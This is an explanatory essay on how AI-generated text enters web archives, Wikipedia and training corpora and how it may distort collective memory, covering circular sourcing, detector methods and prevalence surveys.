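# AI-generated text in the archive and its effect on long-run collective memory

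## How stored text becomes public memory, and where language models enter

Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used them to write web pages, encyclopedia articles, journal papers and school lessons. Libraries and web archives store this material along with everything else. Developers build newer models from the stored copies, and the public reads both the pages and the models' answers. Historians, archivists and computer scientists have begun to ask how generated text (text that a model wrote with little human rewriting) affects the historical record and what people believe about the past.

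### Collective memory, archive and canon

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs gave the term "collective memory" its modern sense in 1925. He held that people recall the past only within "social frames", the shared concerns, experiences and stories that a family, a generation or a nation supplies to its members. People can share a memory of events they did not experience themselves. Assmann (2008), in *Transformations between History and Memory*, repeats the novelist Margaret Atwood's anecdote about a man in rural Ontario who pointed out the barn where "we" hid the women and children when the Fenians, Irish nationalist raiders, invaded, although he was born some sixty years after the raid.

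Collective memory in this sense is what members of a group share and treat as significant about their past, whether or not historians would confirm it. Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025), in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]*, use the psychologist Henry Roediger's shorter definition, "history as people remember it".

Some writers reject the idea of collective memory. Susan Sontag argued that all memory is individual and dies with the person, and that what people call collective memory is a stipulation that this event matters and that this is how it happened. Assmann concedes much of this, agreeing that a nation has no brain and does not "have" a memory. Instead, its institutions "make" one out of texts, images, ceremonies, monuments and school lessons, and individuals then have to learn it. If groups make their memory largely out of texts, a change in who or what writes those texts could change the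 memory.

At any time, a society actively uses only a little of what it stores. In an essay for Erll and Nünning's handbook *Cultural Memory Studies* (2008), Aleida Assmann, a German scholar of literature and culture, used a museum to explain the difference between memory in use and memory in storage. Curators arrange some objects in the galleries to catch visitors' attention and keep many more in the cellar. Assmann calls the actively circulated part of memory the canon, which consists of the few texts, people and events that a society keeps teaching, performing and commemorating. The archive is the part that people merely keep. Its contents are catalogued but uninterpreted, halfway between the canon and oblivion, until a researcher or an artist puts them to new use. Canonical authors can fade into the archive, and forgotten papers can come out of it.

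The archive also acts as a check on official accounts of the past. Assmann's example is George Orwell's *1984*, in which officials must alter or destroy every old document because a single authentic one could discredit the official past. The same essay in Erll and Nünning discusses the nineteenth-century historian Jacob Burckhardt's distinction between "messages", which people addressed to posterity, and "traces", which they left unintentionally. Burckhardt trusted traces more. Generated text is hard to classify this way because a page that a model wrote about a town in 2026 is mostly a trace of whatever documents went into the model, whereas a tax roll from 1870 is a trace of the town whose officials compiled it.

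### Where web text is kept

Three large stores of web text come up repeatedly in research on generated text, and they do different jobs.

Common Crawl is an American nonprofit that runs a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of what it finds. Roughly every month it publishes a new collection, typically of billions of pages, which anyone may download for free. Each collection is a sample that leaves out much of the web. Language model developers have relied on it heavily. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, largely on a filtered version of Common Crawl.

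The Wayback Machine belongs to the Internet Archive, a digital library in San Francisco. It keeps dated captures of web pages. A reader can enter a web address, choose a date and see the page roughly as it was then. Historians and journalists use it to find out what a site contained before its owner changed it.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, regularly releases bulk copies of the encyclopedia's text, called dumps. Some contain only the current articles, while others include every past revision, with the time of each edit and the account or IP address it came from.

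All three are archives in Assmann's sense, though the live Wikipedia is much closer to the canon because people consult it every day. None of them checks whether a page is true or who wrote it before storing it.

### Training and retrieval

Stored text reaches a language model by two routes, of which training is the slower. Developers collect a body of text, called a corpus, and a program splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the parameters capture statistical patterns in the corpus. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that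 recur often, but the parameters don't contain documents that the model can look up. Developers then tune the model further, for instance with sample answers and human ratings.

One consequence is that how often a claim appears in the training data strongly affects what the model produces. Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, note that prediction of this kind tends to promote whatever interpretation prevails in that data. If nine pages give one date for an event and one page gives another, the model will usually favour the first date, even if all nine pages copied it from a single mistaken page. Developers remove duplicates from a corpus before training, but their filters catch identical and nearly identical pages much more reliably than paraphrases.

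The results can be plausible and wrong. In September 2023, Makhortykh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many Jews the Germans killed at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv, in September 1941. ChatGPT answered 30,000 to 60,000, while the established figure is about 33,000. That version of ChatGPT is now more than three years old. For an exhibition in Vienna in 2025, Jahrmann and colleagues had five newer models narrate a game about the murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick in 1936. The models mostly named the right murderer, but they also included people who never existed and people who were already dead. One of the dead was the physicist Ernst Mach, a real and relevant person placed in the right city at the wrong time. A role-playing game invites some invention, so this is weak evidence about how often models err when someone asks a plain question.

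Retrieval happens when the system answers a question. The system sends a query to a search engine or database, then gives the model the text of the pages it gets back along with the user's question. The model writes its answer from both, and its parameters do not change. The answer can link to its sources and reflect a page that went online an hour ago.

A false claim on a page can enter a model's answers by retrieval within hours and disappear once someone corrects the page. Through training, the claim takes months to arrive, because developers must first collect the corpus and build the model. It then stays until they retrain or replace the model, even if the page has since been corrected. Training also changes the relation between archive and canon. In Assmann's account, archived material is inert until a person interprets it, but a training run processes millions of pages that perhaps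 no one has ever read, and any of them can slightly influence answers that many people see.

### The cycle

These pieces form a loop. An invented town, Orrin Falls, can illustrate it. Settlers founded the town at a meeting in 1868, and the minutes are in the county archive. A sawmill had stood on the river since 1851.

1. A model writes. A travel company asks a model for a short history of Orrin Falls. The model has material on both the sawmill and the meeting, runs them together, and gives 1851 as the year of the town's founding.
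2. Someone publishes the text. The company posts the summary on its site, along with pages for several hundred other towns, and no one there reads them through.
3. Other organisations store and index it. A search engine lists the page, Common Crawl copies it, and the Wayback Machine captures it with a date.
4. Later models and readers take it up. A chatbot retrieves the page when a newspaper reporter asks how old the town is. A developer's next training corpus includes it too.
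5. They write again. The reporter files a story in 2026 on the town's 175th anniversary. A Wikipedia editor, who has found no source for the founding date in the article on Orrin Falls, enters 1851 and cites the newspaper.

The next Wikipedia dump then includes the date with a respectable reference, and the loop repeats with a source that looks more credible. Anyone who checks will find the same date on a travel site, in a newspaper, in an encyclopedia and in a chatbot's answer, with no easy way to see that all four go back to one summary. If the council paints 1851 on the welcome sign and the school teaches it, the date has passed from the archive into the canon. The date can still be corrected from the 1868 minutes, which remain in their box, but someone has to suspect an error before they will look.

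The story requires a failure at every step, so catching the error at any one of them would have stopped it. The travel company could have read its own page, a developer's filter could have dropped the page, or the reporter could have telephoned the county archive. Only measurement can show how often real errors make it through every step.

### Circular sourcing before language models

Most of the Orrin Falls story could have happened without a language model. In circular sourcing, one source copies a claim from another, which then cites the copy as if it were independent evidence. This problem is older than the web. While researching *Roots* (1976), the American writer Alex Haley told a group of Gambian experts his family's story of an ancestor, Kunta Kinte, whom slavers had kidnapped near the Gambia River. The experts looked for a griot, a hereditary oral historian, who might confirm it,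 and a man in the village of Juffure told Haley a strikingly similar story. Later critics concluded that the man was not a true griot and was repeating what Haley had told the experts.

Wikipedia made such loops faster and easier to document. *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014) quotes Eric Randall's *New Yorker* account of one that lasted almost six years. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to add that people also call it a Brazilian aardvark. Breves had made the name up and gave no source. About a year later he searched for the phrase and found hundreds of websites using it. The *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from the University of Chicago's press later printed it. By 2014 the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 *Telegraph* story for the nickname. Wikipedia's editors removed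 the name after Randall's article appeared.

The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this pattern "citogenesis", a pun on cytogenesis, the formation of cells, in a November 2011 xkcd strip. In the strip, a user adds an invented fact to Wikipedia, and a rushed writer copies it into an article. When readers flag the claim on Wikipedia as doubtful, an editor finds the article and cites it as the source. Other writers then repeat the claim because it has what looks like a real source.

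Correcting an error does not always break the loop. In February 2009, on the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user added an extra "Wilhelm" to the long list of first names in his Wikipedia entry. According to the user, as reported in The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media*, scores of newspapers, websites and television stations repeated the name unchecked. Wikipedia's editors removed it, but according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009), another edit then restored it, citing one of the press stories. Wikipedia's rule that claims need published support normally protects it from errors, but here the rule helped the false name return.

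Language models leave this mechanism as it was but change the conditions under which it runs. Most plainly, they make text cheaper to produce. Every repetition of "Brazilian aardvark" once took a person to write it, or at least to set up a site that copied Wikipedia, while a model can draft several hundred town histories for very little money. The lower cost leads to more text, and Makhortykh and colleagues observe that generative AI adds to an already abundant supply of material about the past and also changes how people come across it. Clumsy prose or copied paragraphs used to reveal a careless page, but wrong dates in a model's output appear in the same even, competent style as right ones. Finally, one source can now feed many more outlets, because a few companies' models sit behind many chatbots, search pages and writing tools. An error in one model can appear in all the tools that use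 it at once, in different words each time.

That last change also makes errors harder to trace. Randall could show where the aardvark came from because Wikipedia had logged Breves's edit and a Google search turned up no earlier use of the phrase. A model that tends to confuse a sawmill with a town may make the same mistake in a thousand separate conversations, with no first edit to find.

Language models could also reduce the work of checking historical claims. Makhortykh and colleagues count better access to historical materials, for both researchers and the general public, among the possible benefits of generative AI. A model with retrieval could compare the date on the welcome sign with a scan of the minutes in seconds, if someone has scanned them and someone thinks to ask.

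Whether the cycle does lasting damage is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends on three things. The first is how much generated text enters the web, reference works and the scholarly record. The second is how that text changes people's beliefs and later models. For models, the best-known worry is model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones. The third is whether corrections still reach the copies of false accounts, or whether some of those accounts reach lock-in, a state in which they have become very hard to revise.

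## How much of the web is written by models

Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). With 2026 nearly over, no large survey of the web has found anything close to that. The main estimates for 2025 and 2026 run from 10% to about 50%. They differ partly because researchers counted different things, and partly because nobody could observe who wrote each page. Every team relied on a detector, a program that estimates from a text's wording whether a model wrote it.

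### How detectors work

Most of the surveys use a classifier, a program trained on texts known to be written by people or by models until it can tell them apart. Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram Labs, is a small language model that the company retrained for this job. It gives each text a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated). Scores in between can indicate AI-assisted text, in which a person and a model each did a substantial part of the work. Researchers choose a cut-off and flag every page that scores above it. Pangram Labs also sells more accurate versions.

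*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) presents Binoculars, a detector of model-written text that needs no labelled examples. It is based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model's predictions. The log-perplexity is the average negative log probability the model gave to the text's actual tokens. People tend to write less predictable text than models do, so a low value suggests that a model wrote the text.

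Subject matter affects perplexity too. A model that someone asks for a story about a beekeeping astronaut will produce improbable words, while a lawyer's standard contract is highly predictable. Binoculars therefore uses a second model and computes the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are, on average, under the other's:

score = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

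An unusual subject tends to raise both numbers, so most of its effect cancels out. A low score suggests that a model wrote the text, but passages that the models memorised in training also score low. In *DeGenTWeb*, a study of whole websites by He, Govindan and colleagues (2026), the Binoculars-based system classified a site hosting the Bible as AI-generated.

Detectors do worse on short passages, and Binoculars is becoming less reliable on text from the newest models. When He and colleagues made test sites with models released in 2026, their system missed every site from GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In a related test, Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half of them from an up-to-date AI website builder and half from 2014. But running it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and colleagues kept Binoculars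 and treat their results as lower bounds.

### From flags to prevalence

The share of pages that a detector flags is not the prevalence, the share that really contains generated or AI-assisted text. Two error rates separate them. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of generated pages that the detector flags. Specificity (Sp) is the share of human-written pages that it leaves unflagged. If p is the prevalence, then the flagged share q is the sum of the correct flags, p × Se, and the false alarms, (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). Solving for p gives:

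p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, for imperfect diagnostic tests.

For example, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured Open Pangram's error rates in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The detector flagged 72% of the fully generated English texts in a standard test set, and 4.5% of English pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022, when very little web text came from models. So Se is 0.72 and Sp is 0.955. If the detector flags 18% of a set of pages, then p = (0.18 + 0.955 − 1) ÷ (0.72 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.135 ÷ 0.675, or 20%. Here the raw rate is slightly too low because the generated pages the detector misses outnumber the human pages it wrongly flags.

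When generated text is rare, the detector instead overestimates how common it is, and the error is proportionally much larger. At a true prevalence of 2%, the same detector would flag 5.9% of pages, and three quarters of those flags would be wrong. He et al. give a milder example, in which 5% of sites are generated and a detector finds all of them but also flags 1% of human-written sites. Out of 1,000 sites, it flags 50 correctly and 9 or 10 wrongly, so about one flag in six is wrong.

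The correction depends on accurate error rates, which vary with the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's cut-off so that 1% of human text in a benchmark was flagged. On real web pages from before 2022, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, possibly because site templates triggered false positives. Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large sample of web pages known to be model-generated. In the benchmarks, it ranged from 66% to 100% for English but was only 36% for other languages. In the example above, the estimated prevalence would be 22% with a sensitivity of 66% and 16% with a sensitivity of 90%.

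### What each survey counted

Visokay and colleagues ran the largest survey. They drew 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl collections, dated January 2019 to August 2026, and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They ran Open Pangram on every page and also ran Binoculars on pages with English. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates prevalence and error rates together for different kinds of page, rather than applying the formula once. The 30 collections from before 2022 served as a sample of human writing.

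By one estimate, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it rests on the assumption that the detector's false-alarm rate changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. No one can check this directly, because no recent crawl is known to be free of generated text. In a small pilot, Visokay and colleagues let the rate drift from crawl to crawl. In that version of the model, false alarms accounted for the late rise in flags, and estimated prevalence fell towards the end of the series, finishing between 9% and 22%. They could not tell from the pilot data which version was right.

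*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. The raw share of pages that Open Pangram flagged at a cut-off of 0.2 reached 10% in July 2026. The same setting flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably explain little of the 10%. Missed pages may be a larger source of error. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in each crawl had a machine-readable publication date. Among those in the July 2026 crawl dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship.

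Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, studied only new material, which they also tested for similarity, tone and accuracy. They sampled the Wayback Machine's index for each of the 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month with no more than one from any host. They fetched the oldest capture of each address to get as close as possible to the original text. After excluding pages whose longest paragraph had fewer than 100 words or was not in English, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on that paragraph from each remaining page. The detector classified about 35% of new sites as generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT.

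Taking one page per host stops a few huge sites from dominating the sample, but it also gives a content farm with 20,000 articles the same weight as a parish newsletter. The Wayback Machine may first capture a page long after it was published, so some of the "new" pages were probably old, which would lower the figure.

He and colleagues classified whole sites, using 15 pages of English prose from each. They trained a simple classifier to judge whether a site was mostly generated from the spread of its pages' scores on the Binoculars detector. Pooling pages cancels many of the detector's mistakes. On test sites of known origin, the system wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites and missed about 2% of sites made with older models. It flagged 7.3% of 117,069 Common Crawl sites from 2020 to 2026. Among sites whose earliest sampled page dated from January to July 2026, it flagged 20.9%, down from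 a peak of 25.0% for the first half of 2025. He and colleagues suspect that the share fell because Binoculars misses text from newer models. The 2026 group was also small, at 2,839 sites.

The same team sent 10,000 how-to questions to the search engine Bing during 2025. They could classify 18,169 of the sites in the results, and 13.6% of these were mostly AI-generated. For 43.8% of the questions, at least one of the top ten results led to such a site.

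The highest figure is in Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from May 2026. Graphite is a digital marketing agency, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out. Its researchers sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, each with a publication date and hidden markup labeling the page as an article. They ran three commercial detectors on them and averaged the results. A year after ChatGPT's release, 35.9% of new articles were primarily AI-generated. The share reached 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and has stayed level since, at 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

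Graphite tested the detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT and 6,000 that it generated with models. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 1.7% of the human articles and missed 1.1% of the generated ones. Correcting for these errors with the formula lowers the latest figure only from 49.9% to 49.6%. However, the generated test articles were unedited, and Graphite did not check how the detectors handle model drafts that a person has rewritten.

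| Study | Set of pages or sites | Text that counts | Detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, all languages, August 2026 | Generated or AI-edited | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | About 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Generated or AI-edited | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | Generated or AI-edited | Open Pangram | 35% |
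| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, mid-2025 | Generated or AI-assisted | Pangram v3 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly generated | Pangram, Copyleaks, GPTZero | About 50% |
| He and colleagues | English sites first archived January–July 2026 | Whole site mostly generated | Binoculars | 20.9% |
| He and colleagues | Sites in Bing how-to results, 2025 | Whole site mostly generated | Binoculars | 13.6% |

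Four of the five teams used a Pangram detector, so their results are less independent than they look. Pangram gave three of them free credits or access. The fifth team, He and colleagues, used only Binoculars, which Visokay and colleagues found almost uninformative on individual web pages. In recent crawls, Binoculars flagged 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. He and colleagues may get better results from it because they discard pages with little prose and judge fifteen pages at a time.

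### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread in the estimates arises because some studies measure all pages online and others measure only new ones. A crawl made in 2026 picks up everything still online, including pages that people wrote in 2009, so the share of generated text is bound to be lower among all pages than among new pages. The Pew study gives both figures, 10% for all pages and 35% for dated pages published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues measured all pages, while Dolezal and colleagues and Graphite measured new pages.

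Estimates also depend on the unit counted. He and colleagues found 18 generated sites whose advertising income all went into one account. Together the sites had more than 290,000 posts, so they would add 18 to a count of sites but could add 290,000 to a count of pages. A count of articles is narrower than a count of pages because it excludes shop listings, contact pages and forums. Companies publish many articles mainly to attract search traffic, and models make those much cheaper to write.

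The teams also differed in how they separated generated text from AI-assisted text. Visokay's, Pew's and Dolezal's figures include pages that a model only edited. Graphite counted only articles that were mostly AI text. He et al. were the strictest, and in their tests the system flagged at most 3 of 328 sites on which a model had only polished human writing.

These distinctions don't explain the widest gap between two similar measurements. Pew found signs of AI on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated 33% for English-only pages in August, using the same archive and main detector. They had dropped pages with little text, which make up about 42% of what Common Crawl saves, and they found generated text twice as often on long pages as on short ones. They also corrected for missed pages, and their cut-off seems to have been looser, since it flagged 4.5% of old English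 pages and Pew's flagged 1%. They calculate that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English captures without text extraction. Pew's 10% lies below that range, although they write that the range brackets it, so part of the gap is still unexplained. For now, "about a quarter" is best read as an estimate for pages with a substantial amount of text, and "a tenth" as a cautious count for English pages of every kind.

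### A plateau and an acceleration

Graphite found that the share of generated text among new articles stopped rising in early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the share among all pages began rising faster at about the same time. The two findings are compatible, because a stock keeps changing until it matches the flow. If site owners replace a fraction r of all pages each year, the yearly change in the stock is roughly

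r × (share in the flow − share in the stock)

Visokay's growth rates imply that models had written about 11% of the pages on the web by January 2025. If a fifth of pages are replaced each year and models write half of the new ones, their share of all pages rises by 0.2 × (50 − 11), or about 8 points a year, even though their share of new pages isn't growing.

This arithmetic explains continued growth better than it explains a near doubling of the rate. In late 2023 the flow was 36% and the stock near 5%, so the same turnover would already have added about 6 points a year. Growth should then slow as the stock approaches 50%, so something else must have changed. Models may have raised turnover by making text easier to produce. He and colleagues found that established sites that had switched to generated text had 2.3 times as many newly archived addresses after ChatGPT's release as before, while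 other sites had 0.7 times as many.

Generated text also spread to pages that Graphite does not count. On bilingual pages, which make up a quarter of Visokay's total, the share of generated text went from growing 2.7 points a year to 9.2. After weighting by page share, bilingual pages account for nearly half of the overall acceleration. Open Pangram had its 28.5% false-alarm rate on these same pages, so the acceleration is less certain than the long rise since 2022.

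### Where the generated text is

Visokay and colleagues sorted domains (registered names such as harvard.edu) into tiers by PageRank, which scores a domain higher when many well-linked domains link to it. The top tier has only about 900 domains, including those of the European Union, Harvard, the Internet Archive, the *Financial Times* and large platforms such as Wix. The bottom tier contains 90% of all domains. The two lowest tiers include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

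In August 2026, an estimated 11.6% of pages in the top tier contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier. Adjusting for language, page length and type of domain hardly changed the pattern. The two lowest tiers accounted for 79% of the total increase since December 2021.

Generated text is least common on .edu and .gov pages in both sets of estimates. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5% for .com pages, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. Pew's figures for 2026 are much lower but fall in nearly the same order, with about 9% for .com, 4.6% for .org and around 1% for both .edu and .gov.

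Newspapers show a similar split by size. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's commercial detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American papers put online between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% as generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI text, about 9% in all. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was highest for weather reports (27.7%) and lower for crime (5.2%) and for war and conflict (4.3%). Some of the team work for Pangram. The team checked the results by running a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. GPTZero agreed with 98% of the "human" labels and 78% of the AI ones.

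Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only 7 disclosed the use of AI, so readers could seldom have known about it. The prevalence of AI text does not show how much of it is wrong, since an editor can use a model to tidy up an accurate story. But in the same audit, 41% of the articles labelled as fully generated contained claims that a model had made up.

### What this means for a record that readers weight by authority

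Historians, search engines and developers who filter training data all favor some sources over others. Anyone who prefers universities, governments and national newspapers to unknown blogs will encounter less generated text than the page counts suggest. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of the time on Visokay's top tier, which holds only about 4% of the pages.

Generated text affects the record of a small town more than that of a war or a presidency, which thousands of pages on central domains cover. A town like Orrin Falls, the invented example from the previous section, may appear only on travel sites, on local business pages and in one small newspaper, and generated text is most common in these kinds of sources. Historians of small places have long relied on the local paper, often because nothing else recorded an event.

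Search engines may not filter out much generated text either. In He and colleagues' Bing results, generated sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites. In a separate study, Graphite reports that generated articles mostly do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. Both findings could be right, because the studies covered different search tools and one counted sites while the other counted articles.

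A domain can also keep its authority after the people who earned it have left. Two thirds of the generated sites in the Bing results had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some owners had switched from human-written to generated text, and others had taken over an abandoned address. CGS.org belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, in 1997 and later hosted generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. A reader who judged those posts by the age of the domain would trust them too much, unless they checked the older captures and noticed that the site had changed hands.

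## Generated text on Wikipedia: how it enters and how it is removed

Unlike most of the sites in those surveys, Wikipedia keeps a public log of every edit, so researchers can see when a sentence was added and how long it stayed.

Automated writing on Wikipedia is older than language models. In 2002 a program called rambot turned US census tables into short articles, and the vast majority of English Wikipedia's articles on American towns, cities and counties began that way. Rambot put the numbers into stock sentences, so readers could check them against the census. A language model composes its own sentences, which may not be based on any source.

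### Routes in

New contributors to the English edition often submit an article as a draft, and a volunteer decides whether to publish it. Models have made drafts very easy to produce. In 2025 one reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*. Some submitters want to promote something. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 panel where the organization's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said that promoters once had to work to imitate Wikipedia's neutral tone and no longer do. Ross added that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become targets for promotion.

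Other generated text is added to existing articles, where no reviewer has to approve it first. For example, someone added paragraphs written by a model to the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, with references to German and French publications. The publications were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different organism (林, 2026, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*).

Generated text also enters Wikipedia through students. Wiki Education, an American nonprofit, helps university teachers assign Wikipedia articles as coursework, and its programs bring in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia. Most of these students mean well and have never edited before. Some have also unknowingly picked up generated text by copying a section of an existing article into a practice page to improve it.

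Paid translators have added generated text in bulk. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit, pays people monthly stipends to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a job posting in which OKA offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, expected 5 to 20 articles a week, and said its output was more than 1,500 articles. In a public spreadsheet, OKA told translators to paste an article's opening section into Gemini or ChatGPT and keep any suggestions that made it more readable without changing its meaning. An earlier version recommended Grok, the model behind the rival encyclopedia Grokipedia.

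AI translation can introduce errors even when the model has a finished article to work from. Ellia Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the first few OKA translations on a list and found swapped sources and new sentences with no source. In an article on the French Senate election of 1879, whole paragraphs cited unrelated material. A draft about the noble French La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but that page did not mention them. Lebleu took the articles in order rather than selecting bad ones, but the sample was too small to give an error rate. Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, accepted that errors occur. He told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour and sets no quota, and that some of the worst cases came from translators who had produced unusually many articles for the hours they worked.

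### Editions that few speakers read

Machine translation has done more damage to Wikipedia editions in small languages, where there may be nobody to notice a bad sentence. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025. Many of the articles came from outsiders who could not read what they were posting and thought they were helping.

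Greenlandic no longer has its own Wikipedia. About 60,000 people speak the language, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. On 12 September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the edition. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee described most of the articles as short or unintelligible. Contributors had first used experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had been deleting such pages more or less alone. The committee decided to move any remaining content to the Incubator, a site where volunteers prepare new language editions.

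For a language with little other text online, Wikipedia can be a large part of the text available for training translation programs. If its articles are bad machine translations, the next program is trained on them, and well-meaning outsiders then use that program to write more articles. A few thousand bad articles would hardly affect a translation program for English, which has so much other text, but they could be most of the training material for Greenlandic.

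### Generated sites as sources

Wikipedia articles can also cite generated text on other sites. Next, a French technology news outlet, has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that consist largely of generated articles. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (November 2026) reported that 2,187 of them, about one in nine, appeared as sources on Wikipedia, in more than 30,000 references and footnotes. As in the Orrin Falls case from the first section, a person may write every word of a Wikipedia article but take a date from a page that no one checked. The count does not measure how many of the cited claims are false.

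### How much there is

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, made the first widely cited estimate of how many new Wikipedia articles contain AI-generated text. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024, and on new articles in German, French and Italian. They set each detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5% of the new English articles and a smaller share in the other three languages. If about 1 percentage point of the English figure is false positives, about 4% of the new English articles were correctly flagged, and the detectors may have missed others. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their subjects or took one side of a controversy.

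Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, found a much smaller effect, of about 1% in certain categories of article. They looked for a change in the language of Wikipedia as a whole, most of which people wrote before 2022. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles and gains roughly 500 a day, or 2.6% a year. If a fifth of those new articles were generated, the generated share of the encyclopedia would rise by only about half a percentage point a year. A figure near 1% for the whole is therefore compatible with a much higher share among new articles. The figure also doesn't mean that one article in a hundred is generated, since light editing of many articles could shift the language by the same amount.

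Huang and colleagues also simulated what could happen if models rewrote more of Wikipedia. One simulation concerned translation programs, which researchers often test on sentences from Wikipedia and score by how closely their output matches a reference translation. If a model has influenced the reference, other models' translations will tend to resemble it, and their scores will rise although they translate no better. Huang and colleagues found that scores could be inflated in this way and that the models' ranking could change. In the other simulation, systems that answered questions by retrieving articles could become less effective when a model had altered those articles. These are possible effects, not measurements of damage that has already happened.

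The most recent estimates come from Lebleu, who co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that finds and repairs generated text. In an interview that *IEEE Spectrum* published on 21 October 2026, Lebleu said that Pangram, the commercial detector that several of the web surveys used, flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026.

These figures are three or four times the 2024 figure, but they are hard to compare with it. More people were using chatbots by 2025, and Pangram catches generated text that Binoculars misses. Lebleu's figures also include drafts, many of which reviewers reject, so the share among published articles is probably lower. The decline in early 2026 may mean that fewer people submitted generated text after English Wikipedia first restricted it in November 2025, or that more people disguised it well enough to pass the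 detector.

### A real source that does not support the sentence

The most detailed evidence about what is wrong with generated articles comes from Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026. Ross listed all 3,078 new articles that participants in the organization's programs had created since 2022 and ran them through Pangram, which flagged 178, or 5.8%. None of these dated from before ChatGPT's release, and the share of articles flagged rose from term to term afterwards. About half of the staff then spent a month of summer 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

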